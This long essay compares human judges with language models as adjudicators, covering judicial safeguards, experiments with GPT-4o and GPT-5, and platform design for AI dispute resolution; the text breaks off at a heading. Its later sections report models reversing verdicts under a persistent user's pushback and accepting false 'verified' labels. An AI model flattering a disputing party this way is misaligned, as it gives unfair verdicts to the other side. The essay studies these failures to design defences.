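Under the Stuart kings, English judges generally served at the monarch's pleasure. James I dismissed his chief justice, Sir Edward Coke, in 1616 after repeated clashes over royal power. The *Act of Settlement, 1701* gave judges fixed salaries and let them serve *quamdiu se bene gesserint* ("as long as they behave well"), with effect from the Hanoverian succession in 1714. Both Houses of Parliament could still ask for a judge's removal, but the monarch could no longer dismiss one over an unwelcome ruling. Parliament repealed the clause for England and Wales in 1881, but by then a newer statute gave judges similar security.

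The US Constitution gives federal judges the same protection in English, with the words "hold their Offices during good Behaviour" (Justia, *Article III of the U.S. Constitution. Judicial Department*).

A government can pressure judges without dismissing any, by promoting compliant ones or steering sensitive cases to judges it trusts. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985) therefore call for promotion to be based on objective factors such as ability and experience, and leave the assignment of cases to the courts. They allow removal only for incapacity or behaviour that makes a judge unfit for office, and call for a fair hearing when a judge faces a complaint.

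These principles have two weaknesses. The first is that governments can ignore them. Thirty-four years after their adoption, a special rapporteur reported to the United Nations (2019) that more progress was needed, particularly against corruption. The second is that they allow judges to serve fixed terms, so a judge who faces an election next spring meets the standard but has good reason to think about the voters.

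### Pay and lawsuits

Alexander Hamilton argued for protecting judges' pay in *Federalist No. 79* (The Great Thinkers), writing in 1788 that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Article III therefore forbids Congress to reduce a sitting judge's pay. It allows increases because Hamilton expected money to lose value and federal judges might serve for life. The president's pay can't rise or fall during a term, which lasts only four years.

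Inflation can still reduce the value of a judge's pay if Congress does nothing. Congress once cancelled scheduled pay rises for federal officials in four consecutive years. According to Justia, the Compensation Clause protected judges only in the two years when the rise had already taken effect. Because legislators can grant or withhold a rise, they keep some of the power over judges that worried Hamilton.

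The Supreme Court of Canada addressed financial pressure on judges in the 1997 Provincial Judges Reference, after three provinces had cut judges' pay along with that of other public employees. The court allowed governments to cut, raise or freeze judges' pay, but only after consulting an independent commission. A government that rejects the commission's advice must give reasons that a court can review. The court also barred judges from negotiating their pay with the government, which is a party to many of the cases they hear. The commissions' advice isn't binding, and judges' associations have sued governments that rejected it, leaving other judges to decide what judges should earn.

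A protected salary doesn't help if the judge earns extra for reaching a particular verdict. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the judge was also the mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people. During Prohibition, he tried alcohol possession cases without a jury. He received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for acquitting him. Such payments added about $100 a month to his salary. The village also kept part of the fines, and the mayor had said he would continue the "Liquor Court" only if the village needed the money.

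The Supreme Court reversed the conviction without finding that the mayor had been dishonest. It accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but held that due process can't depend on men "of the highest honor and the greatest self-sacrifice". Its test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Courts thus assume that ordinary judges respond to incentives, and they remove the temptation instead of looking for judges who can resist it. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor kept none of the money, but the Court applied the same test because the fines supported a town budget he was responsible for.

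A losing party might also try to punish a judge with a lawsuit. Under the UN principles, judges should have personal immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, though a party can still appeal or seek compensation from the state. This lets judges rule against a rich and angry litigant without risking their own money. It also protects judges who do serious harm. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld immunity for Harold Stump, an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl.

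### How elections affect sentences

Trial judges in 39 American states must periodically stand for re-election, which has let researchers measure how judges respond when a verdict could lose them their jobs. Huber and Gordon (2004) argue in *Accountability and Coercion* that judges who want to stay in office should sentence more harshly as the vote approaches, since losing the job next month matters more than losing it in several years. Most voters know little about a judge's record, so one publicised case can settle their opinion. They are also more likely to hear about a sentence that was too short, for example because the offender commits another crime, than about one that was too long.

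Huber and Gordon studied more than 22,000 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote on whether to keep them. Sentences became longer as the vote approached. The researchers attributed at least 1,818 years of imprisonment to this effect, or about a month per case.

In *Crime, punishment, and politics*, Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) found that elections also had a substantial effect on sentencing in Washington State. They studied sentences by 265 judges between 1995 and 2006, a period with three elections. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. Much of the increase came from sentences above the range in the state's guidelines, which judges imposed 50% more often by the end of the cycle. So the pressure had much of its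 effect where judges had discretion. Similarly, models in the Wikipedia experiment favoured the user more when judging blame than when judging whether an attack had occurred.

This is close to a natural swap test, since the sentence for a robbery shouldn't depend on how soon the judge faces the voters.

A later study, Cohen, Klement and Neeman's *Judicial Decision Making* (2015), also used Pennsylvania data, but concluded that before an election, judges known as strict become milder and judges known as lenient become harsher. Both results could be right if the lenient judges' increases outweigh the strict judges' reductions. Either way, a defendant's sentence would depend partly on how the judge had sentenced other people.

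Dippel and Poyker pose a broader challenge in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*. They collected data from ten states and found the cycle only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. Competition seems to explain the difference best. Judges gave harsher sentences when they faced a competitive campaign, but in some states few ever do. Elections may still influence judges in the other seven states, since a judge who worried about voters all the time would be equally harsh every year and show no cycle. But the comparison suggests that judges respond mainly to threats they have reason to take seriously.

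### Arbitrators who need the next case

Private arbitrators have less protection than elected judges. They are paid by the case, and they get more work only if the parties or an arbitration provider choose them again. Suppose the contractor's standard contract sends every dispute to arbitration. He may be back next year in a dispute with another customer, while the homeowner will probably never need an arbitrator again, so an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the contractor.

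*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) looked for signs of this in cases that the American Arbitration Association administered under clauses written by employers. Employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases that ended in an award. They won less often against employers that appeared in several cases, and also when the arbitrator had handled more than one case with the same employer.

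Large employers can afford experienced lawyers and can settle the claims they expect to lose, which may explain why employees do worse against them. This explains less well why employees do worse when an employer appears repeatedly before the same arbitrator. Arbitrators may have changed their rulings to win business, or employers may have kept choosing arbitrators who already tended to agree with them. Employees would be at a disadvantage either way, but protecting arbitrators' pay would help only if arbitrators were adjusting their rulings.

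Providers may also drop arbitrators who rule against companies. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor, told Congress that the National Arbitration Forum stopped giving her a credit card company's cases after she ruled for a consumer. The Forum gave up consumer arbitration in 2009, after Minnesota's attorney general sued it over undisclosed ties to the debt collection industry.

The main legal remedy is disclosure. In 1968 the US Supreme Court set aside an award because the arbitrator hadn't revealed that one of the parties had paid him about $12,000 in consulting fees over several years. Disclosure gives the other side a chance to object, but it doesn't end the arbitrator's dependence on repeat customers. It may also come too late for a homeowner who has already signed the standard contract. American courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

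### What a judge may read and hear

A judge with no stake in a case can still be misled by a story that the other side never gets to answer. *Ex parte* communication is contact with a judge about a case without the other side's knowledge or participation. The American Bar Association bans it in Rule 2.9 of its model code for judges, which states adopt with their own changes. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) bars judges from starting, permitting or considering such contact, whether it comes from a party, a lawyer or an outsider.

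A judge may still talk to one side alone about scheduling or an emergency if the conversation avoids the substance of the case and gives neither side an advantage, but must promptly tell the other side about it. With both parties' consent, a judge may also meet each of them separately to try to settle a civil case. The judge can't look up facts about joists online, because the parties would have no chance to dispute them. If the homeowner emails the judge about the deck without permission, the judge has to tell the contractor what she wrote. But if she writes to a model in a chat, the contractor may never find out.

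The ban on private contact with judges works only if people obey it or judges report what they receive. *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) describes how judges on the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, received a flood of partisan emails during a case about a presidential executive order. The court's technicians built a filter, but many messages had already arrived, so the clerk notified all the parties. Judges sometimes break the rule themselves. *Ex Parte Communications Court Class*, training material from the National Center for State Courts, lists an Ohio judge who asked a prosecutor to prepare the sentencing order in a death penalty case and a West Virginia judge who telephoned the president of a company that was a party to a case. Both received public reprimands or admonishments, but private contact goes unpunished if nobody reports it.

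Rules of evidence limit what the parties can present in open court. US federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, as it might with a gruesome photograph that proves little. The rules also restrict second-hand statements, because the other side can't question a person who isn't there. These rules work best with a jury, since the judge can exclude the photograph before the jurors see it. A judge who decides alone usually has to look at the photograph to rule on it, and must then try to disregard it if it is excluded. Small claims courts, where the deck dispute might have gone, often relax the rules because many of their users have no lawyer.

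A contractor who offered an opinion as an engineer would face further checks in a federal court. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party who calls an expert to show that the witness is qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and has applied reliable methods to sufficient facts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it produces errors. If the judge admits the opinion, the homeowner's lawyer can cross-examine the contractor about his licence, his inspection of the joists and the $1,500 he hopes to collect.

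Neither check is foolproof. Few judges are engineers, so a poor method may impress them if it sounds rigorous. Cross-examination requires skill, and a homeowner without a lawyer may not know what to ask. Each side usually chooses and pays its own experts, so even a well-qualified witness may be partisan.

### When a judge must step aside

Courts can't filter out an influence that comes from a judge's own life, such as a brother who is suing or shares in a company on trial, so recusal gives the case to another judge. The Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity requires judges to withdraw if they can't decide impartially, or if a reasonable observer might think they can't. Judges are exempt from this rule if no other court can hear the case, or if delay could cause a serious injustice.

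The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) concerned a judge who refused to withdraw from a case. A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies in a lawsuit against Massey, a coal company. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, three times what Benjamin's own campaign committee spent. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote. He refused three times to step aside from the appeal and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award.

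Benjamin said that he had found no evidence of bias, and the US Supreme Court didn't dispute his sincerity, but it ruled five to four that he should have withdrawn anyway. Judges can misunderstand their own motives, and other people can't easily check a judge's account of them. The court therefore asked whether the average judge in Benjamin's position would be likely to stay neutral, given "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". It considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to the rest of the campaign, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing, since Blankenship already knew that the appeal was coming.

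Caperton had won the right to a court without Benjamin, the judge his opponent had helped to elect. The case went back to West Virginia, where the court, now without Benjamin, threw out the award again, this time by four votes to one.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that a "probability of bias" was too vague a standard for judges to apply. Antonin Scalia added that it would give lawyers another way to game litigation. This concern has some merit, because a party who dislikes a judge has a reason to allege bias. Parties can also try to create bias by insulting a judge, and if every insult were disqualifying, they could remove any judge this way. The Supreme Court has required a new judge for a contempt trial after a defendant viciously insulted the first one, but it has held that not every attack on a judge requires disqualification.

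A challenged judge often makes the first decision about his own recusal, as Benjamin did. This is a problem because a judge who can't see his own bias is poorly placed to rule on it.

### Reasons and panels

Judges who have to publish their reasons must justify a ruling for a favoured party. A judge who wanted to please the mayor's brother, for example, would have to explain why "fix whatever's rotten" was not written approval. The contractor and an appeal court could then compare that explanation with the contract.

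But a judge can give respectable reasons for a verdict that had another cause. The West Virginia majority relied on a contract clause about where lawsuits could take place and on an earlier judgment from another state. These legal grounds were unrelated to Benjamin's election, and nobody could tell from them alone whether the campaign spending had affected his vote.

A panel makes it harder to change a verdict by influencing one judge. Suppose that some form of pressure has a 20% chance of swaying any given judge, independently of the others. If p is that chance, the probability that it sways at least two judges out of three is:

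3p² − 2p³

If each of three judges independently has a 20% chance of giving way to pressure, at least two give way about 10% of the time, half the risk with a single judge. If a threat to cut the whole court's pay frightened all three judges or none of them, the risk would still be 20%. A panel can also increase the risk when the pressure is strong. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of giving way, at least two do so about 65% of the time.

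A forceful colleague can also pressure the other judges on a panel. The Judicial Group's code requires judges to be independent of their colleagues in decisions they must make for themselves, though this is hard to enforce. If the other judges are evenly divided, as they were in both West Virginia votes with Benjamin, a single compromised judge can still decide the case.

### Appeals and the last word

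The losing party can appeal to judges who have no earlier ruling of their own to defend, and the winner can respond to the loser's arguments. In most US federal civil cases, the loser has 30 days to file an appeal. The appeal judges normally work from the record of the first hearing. They consider questions of law afresh but accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.

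Deference to the trial judge's findings saves an appeal court from repeating every trial, but too much of it can leave bias uncorrected. In Tumey's case, a higher court could reject the mayor's view of the evidence only if it was so plainly wrong that it suggested a mistake, bias or a wilful disregard of duty. If the mayor had convicted people in every close case and collected his costs each time, those convictions could easily have survived review. Appeals also cost money, which may make them pointless in a dispute over $1,500. An appeal court may also face pressure itself, as happened in Caperton's case after he won at trial.

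Once the appeals are over, a losing party generally can't bring the same claim again, so she can't wear down the court by repeating it. The UN principles also protect court decisions from pressure by governments, which may not revise them except through judicial review or a lawful reduction of a sentence.

New evidence can reopen a case, but in US federal courts the party relying on it usually has to apply within a year and show that she couldn't have found it in time with reasonable diligence. The homeowner's text withdrawing her approval would probably fail that test, because it was on her own phone throughout. The court might then leave a wrong verdict in place. Legal systems accept some mistakes of this kind because reopening cases without such limits would favour whichever party had more time and money to keep arguing.

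## Models and human judges on the same cases

Courts adopted these protections because litigants, governments and voters can sway judges. A model with known faults might still be the better choice if the judge it would assist or replace is easier to sway. The most direct way to compare them is to give both the same case and vary something that shouldn't affect the ruling.

### The general who expressed regret

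In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent supplies to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing it was killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The two sides agreed on the facts and disputed only whether the law required his help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. If it did, the tribunal had to acquit him.

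Some judges heard the appeal of Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired the United Serbia Party. Others heard the appeal of Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped to run a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers wrote that he deeply regretted the bloodshed. These differences had no bearing on guilt, because both men had given the same kind of help and known about the same kind of crimes. The researchers also varied a recent ruling by the same tribunal. In one version, the ruling rejected the "specific direction" requirement. In the other, its description of the offence included the requirement.

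The judges upheld the sympathetic Horvat's conviction 45 percentage points less often than the other general's, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors who answered a survey had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. If the 45-point gap is accurate, at least 45% of the judges would have ruled differently had they been given the other general's case. With only 32 judges, the margin of error is about 30 points either way.

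The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. Publishing those reasons would therefore not have helped Vuković's lawyers discover why he lost.

The judges' indifference to the precedent is easier to defend, since Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose a weak one that an experienced judge might reasonably give little weight. But the precedent's weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent, even though one version included a precedent that strongly favoured the defendant.

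### GPT-4o hears the same appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o nearly the same task and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not. In one set of 25 runs with the sympathetic general, the model upheld the conviction every time.

Law students had behaved similarly. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 91 students at elite US law schools with 31 judges and found that the students responded to the law and not to sympathy. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reported that the students followed precedent 85% of the time and GPT-4o over 90%. Its claim that sympathy swayed the judges "65% of the time" is harder to interpret, because each judge saw only one general's case.

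Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran reported "little success" with these prompts in the January 2025 version of the paper and no success in the revised abstract.

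*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes this to something deep in the model's architecture. The experiment can't show that, because it tested only a few prompts on one model, and training could explain the result just as well.

The failed prompts count partly in the model's favour as an adjudicator, because its deployer told it to weigh something irrelevant to guilt and it did not. Its strong response to the precedent is more ambiguous. GPT-4o may have applied the principle that a tribunal should generally follow its own rulings, or it may have given too much weight to a citation, as other models did when a note mentioned a "verified source". If a weak precedent can change the verdict, each party has a reason to find or invent one.

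### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a different case. The human results come from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. According to Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger was injured while riding with a friend. The judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming or South Dakota and decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim.

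One court's instructions for choosing between state laws are a rule, and the other's are a standard. A rule gives a fixed answer, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard, such as applying the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, leaves more to the judge. Legal scholars generally expect rules to constrain judges more. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were.

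GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer in every run, under both the rule and the standard. Sympathy can't have changed any of their verdicts, because a changed verdict would have been wrong. The human judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Who decided | Case | Effect of sympathy | Effect of the law |
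|---|---|---|---|
| 32 federal judges | War-crimes appeal | 45-point gap between defendants | No detectable effect of precedent |
| 91 law students | War-crimes appeal | Not associated with decisions | Strongly associated with decisions |
| GPT-4o | War-crimes appeal | None found | Strong effect of precedent |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | No evidence of an effect | Weak evidence at best |
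| GPT-5 | Car accident | None | Followed the law every time |

GPT-5's perfect score shows that it could apply a stated test reliably, which is useful in a judge, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle disputes where competent lawyers disagree over what the test requires. The task was narrow and technical, the kind that federal judges often give a law clerk for a memo before considering it themselves. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a standard gives judges discretion and that some departures may be legitimate uses of it. South Dakota's law on the point is also somewhat unsettled.

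The experiment with the car accident case also did not confirm that sympathy sways judges. The results may differ because a general implicated in massacres probably stirs stronger feelings than a party to a car accident. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since an experiment with 61 judges could easily miss an effect of 20 percentage points.

### Things that judges struggle to ignore

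Other experiments suggest that the war-crimes result was not due to chance. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, found that judges' feelings about litigants influenced their rulings in hypothetical cases, even though judges take oaths to put such feelings aside.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski had earlier tested whether judges can disregard information that the law forbids them to use. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, they found that judges had difficulty ignoring demands made in settlement talks and a confidential conversation between a lawyer and a client. Suppose the contractor in the deck dispute had privately offered to settle for $500. He may only have wanted to avoid a hearing, but a judge who knew about the offer might find it hard to award him the full $1,500.

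The judges were better at ignoring a statement that the police had obtained improperly. According to *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post on the research, 17.7% of the judges who never heard the statement convicted the defendant, compared with 20.7% of those who heard it and suppressed it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So judges can sometimes set information aside, though the study may have missed a small effect.

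Some of these "failures" may be deliberate. *Intentionally Biased* (2019) argues that people often choose to use information they are supposed to ignore. A judge who has read a client's confession to his lawyer may think it unjust to rule as if she hadn't read it. The judges who favoured Horvat may likewise have thought that a remorseful man deserved mercy.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner pointed out that law students, like the models, are formalists and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He thinks experienced judges depart from the rules partly because they know when the rules produce injustice.

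He may be right about judging in general, but his argument is weaker for this appeal. The judges had to decide whether the general had committed a crime, and regret expressed afterwards can't change that, although it might justify a shorter sentence. The judges also did not mention the regret in their reasons, so neither side could dispute it. GPT-4o passed this swap test, but the judges as a group did not.

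### A fact in the file and a person to please

A general's remorse did not affect GPT-4o's verdicts, but GPT-4o was also one of the two models whose verdicts Dutta and Moharir reversed about half the time by disputing them as a dissatisfied user would. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Part of the likely explanation is that the model reads about Horvat's regret in a brief from a researcher, who asks for a decision and takes no side. The model therefore has no user's position to agree with.

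A complaint differs from a sympathetic fact in the case file. It is the message the model has to answer next, it comes from the person whose approval the model learned in training to win, and it usually makes clear which answer that person wants. When a homeowner writes "that's wrong, look again," she makes it harder for the model to give an agreeable reply without changing the verdict.

The texts that models learn from probably matter as well. Posner argues that models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, and not the motives behind it. The war-crimes judges are an example, since their sympathy showed in their decisions but not in the reasons they gave. A model that learned judging from such reasons would learn to discuss the precedent and leave out the defendant's character. Judicial opinions contain far fewer examples of a judge answering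 a litigant's fourth angry message. A model in that situation has to rely on what it learned as an assistant, and assistants are often right to give a dissatisfied user something different.

Newer models show the same vulnerability, even on questions with a right answer. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (2026) describes a July 2026 exchange with a paid version of ChatGPT about whether a simple argument was sound. When asked repeatedly, ChatGPT changed its answer from a qualified yes to no and back to yes, without receiving any relevant new information. This was only one conversation, but GPT-5.6 Terra also often gave in to a persistent user in the tests by Tang and colleagues. A model that can apply a legal test without error evidently won't always stand by the result.

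"A person to please" is shorthand and may not describe the mechanism exactly. Hiding the answer from the user made little difference in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, and even messages that supported a verdict could unsettle Dutta and Moharir's judges. Some models may therefore be reacting simply to somebody reopening the question, which a sympathetic defendant in a case file doesn't do either.

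Sympathetic facts can bias a model's judgment. In Lee's conflicts between a professor and a student, three models protected the student more than the professor given the same medical report, even though neither person was the user. Pleas for pity had little effect in grading tasks, but those tasks didn't involve anyone who had lost a home or a job.

An experiment on the deck dispute could separate the two influences. Suppose the homeowner has recently lost her husband. In the first version, the agreed facts would include her loss. In the second, she would mention it in her statement before the ruling, and in the third, she would mention it while disputing the ruling. In the fourth, she would dispute the ruling without mentioning it. If only the last two versions changed the verdict, and by similar amounts, her insistence would be the cause. Posner and Saran tested the equivalent of the first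 version.

That experiment has not been run on human judges either. The judges in the war-crimes study gave their rulings, and no lawyer for Vuković then told them they were wrong. Sentencing by judges facing election shows that people who can punish a judge can influence the judge's decisions, but a homeowner in a chat has no such power. The evidence suggests that sympathy sways judges more easily than it sways the models tested. There are no figures comparing how judges and models respond when someone insists on the same complaint.

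### What the comparison can't settle

Counting runs of a model as separate judges can make the model look more reliable than it is. The 32 judges were different people with different views, whereas 25 runs of GPT-4o are closer to one judge deciding 25 times. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. Lower variation is valuable if it means that similar defendants get similar sentences, but it also means that a mistaken view would affect every defendant.

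Different models can disagree as sharply as judges do. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract for a more profitable opportunity when damages could fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. The models were advising one party, not ruling between two, but the gap is a good reason not to generalise from one model's performance as a judge.

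The models may also have been trained on the materials. Spamann hoped his judges would be unfamiliar with the tribunal's law, but a language model's training data probably includes some of it. Harvard has published the mock briefs, and the 2016 paper labels the defendants' characteristics legally irrelevant. Recall of the real outcome can't explain why GPT-4o's decisions followed whichever precedent it received, but recognising the experiment might help a model identify which facts it should ignore. Liu (2026) tested five models for biases in sentencing and altered the vignettes from earlier research to reduce this risk.

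No one went to prison or paid damages, either. Holste and Spamann (2023) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to tell us much about courts. These two experiments are among the better ones by that standard, since the judges had real legal documents and close to an hour to study them. But judges might be more careful with the precedent or less open to sympathy if they knew that their ruling would be public and that a higher court might reverse it.

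The biggest limitation of both experiments for an adversarial dispute is that they used fixed written materials, which nobody could adapt to the judge. The general's remorse took up a few lines in a lawyer's brief. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gives simulated jurors longer statements, of about 15 sentences, in which defendants plead for sympathy, justify themselves or express remorse. But even those defendants can't see how a juror is reacting and try something else, as the homeowner can each time the model replies.

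## Safeguards for a model that adjudicates

Courts protect judges by controlling their incentives, what information reaches them and what happens to their decisions. A platform that uses a model as an adjudicator can copy much of this, but incentives are the hardest part. Tenure works because judges think about their future, so a judge who can't lose the job over a ruling has less to fear from a mayor who dislikes it. A sycophantic model sides with a party because training inclined it to agree, and no promise about its future would change that. The nearest equivalent to tenure is to keep the model unchanged throughout a case and deny both parties any control over it.

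### Who chooses, instructs and retrains the model

A developer can update a model without changing the product's name. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) mentions such silent changes as a drawback of using commercial models as judges. An update can invalidate earlier swap tests of an adjudicator. A platform should therefore use the same model version throughout a case and record it with the instructions and settings, so that whoever hears an appeal can rerun the case.

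Keeping the same model version for every dispute also makes the process easier to game. A contractor who knows which model will decide can test twenty drafts of his statement on it and submit the one that wins most often. The platform could make this harder by choosing at random among several tested models after both sides have submitted their statements.

Neither party should pick the model. The contractor's standard contract could name one that he has found tends to favor builders, just as an employer can keep choosing arbitrators who tend to rule in its favor. He would then have an advantage without pressuring the model.

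Control over the model's instructions can matter as much. In June 2026, Laddha and colleagues tested small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. The researchers then added standing instructions that gave the judge one of six personas: Strict, Lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety or Helpfulness. Some judges answered in one word, and others reasoned at length first. The table shows some of the results.

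| Judge | Form of verdict | Accuracy without a persona | Lowest accuracy with a persona | Persona responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.5% | 89.3% | Safety |
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.6% | 89.3% | Lenient |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.2% | 86.7% | Helpfulness |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.6% | 75.7% | Strict |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One word | 86.8% | 76.6% | Lenient |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoned | 83.7% | 78.3% | Strict |

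The best judges hardly changed, while two weaker ones lost 10 to 12 points. Reasoning made Phi-4-mini far more sensitive to its persona but Llama less sensitive, so asking for reasons first is not a reliable defence.

The steadiness of the best judges offers only limited reassurance. They were given the correct answer, which left little room for leniency, but nobody can give a model the correct answer to the deck dispute. Accuracy can also stay level when a judge becomes more lenient, because it may wrongly pass some bad solutions and rightly pass some good ones that it used to reject. A company that deploys a model to handle complaints about itself should not also write the model's instructions.

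Developers should not use the parties' ratings of verdicts in later training. People in a dispute give higher ratings to a model that takes their side, and a contractor, who has more disputes than a homeowner, would supply more of the ratings.

### When the model's maker is a party

Suppose the homeowner's next dispute is with Anthropic, over a subscription charge, and the platform uses Claude. This is a recusal problem, and a different adjudicator should decide the dispute. As with the judge in Caperton's case, the homeowner shouldn't have to prove that Claude favours Anthropic, and Claude's assurance that it can be fair shouldn't settle whether it should hear the case.

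A model should not adjudicate cases in which its developer is a party. The same rule should cover cases that matter to the developer for other reasons, such as a dispute over whether a shop must honour a discount that the shop's chatbot invented. A human adjudicator is a safer replacement than another developer's model, which may not be neutral because developers compete and sometimes invest in one another.

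A swap test could show how serious the problem is. It would keep the facts of the subscription dispute the same but replace the model's maker with a competitor and then with an invented firm. Asking the model to describe its maker would tell us less, because a model might criticise the company in conversation and still rule for it. The model might also over-correct and rule against its maker too often, as some models did with users in the bets. Passing the test on refunds wouldn't show that the model could fairly judge a claim that its maker had copied someone's book.

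### Whether training can supply impartiality

Developers could also try to train the disposition they want. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) found that some alignment training, which aims to shape a model's values and conduct, carries over to very different situations. Training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

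Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the experiments show that the right training material can have broad effects, while Lindsey's assessment suggests developers can't count on them.

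For an adjudicator, the failure to improve on separate audits is the more useful warning. A model rewarded for giving the same verdict in both speaking orders may learn to do so but still accept a false "verified" label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ignored such labels but gave in to a persistent user. Tests of a trained adjudicator should therefore include kinds of pressure that were not in its training.

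### One record for both sides

A platform can control what the model reads more easily than it can change how the model tends to behave. Warning prompts have worked only partly, and removing a direction from a model's internal states is not yet a remedy, so the platform also needs to protect the case file.

The first step is to replace the chat with a single shared record. The platform collects the contract, the invoice, the texts and both statements, shows everything to both parties, lets them answer each other, and then submits the file to the model. Because the platform submits the file, neither the homeowner nor the contractor is the user, and neither can see how the model responds and then try a different approach. The contractor would also see any compliment the homeowner wrote to the model.

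The platform can also rewrite the statements in a neutral third person, so that "I never agreed to this" becomes "The homeowner says she did not agree to the extra work". *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations* (Hong et al., 2025) found that prompting a model to take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in a debate scenario. That prompt changed the model's perspective, which is different from rewriting people's statements.

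Rewriting the parties' statements has helped less. Retelling Reddit quarrels in the third person did little to stop two older models from clearing both sides of blame, and the leading models of 2026 barely favor the narrator on average, so there is little bias of that kind to remove. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, changing only the point of view altered about a quarter of verdicts. If the form of a statement matters that much, putting both statements in the same form at least treats the parties alike. It would also remove the angry tone that made good answers lose so many verdicts in Subramanian's tests.

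Rewriting can also introduce errors. A model that summarises the contractor's account might omit the date of a text or adopt his description of what happened. The platform should therefore reproduce evidence word for word, rewrite only the argument, let each party correct the rewritten version of its statement, and keep the originals in the file.

The platform should remove any credential that is irrelevant to the dispute or can't be checked. If the contractor's engineering licence bears on whether the joists were rotten, someone should check it with the licensing board. Only the platform should be able to mark a document "verified", and the label should specify what was verified. A confirmed licence proves that the engineer exists and is qualified, but it doesn't prove that her report is right. The platform can also check that every cited case or manual exists before the model sees the citation.

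The better writer can still win despite these safeguards. A neutral rewrite may narrow the difference in fluency, but it can't add an argument the homeowner never thought of.

### Running the case in both orders

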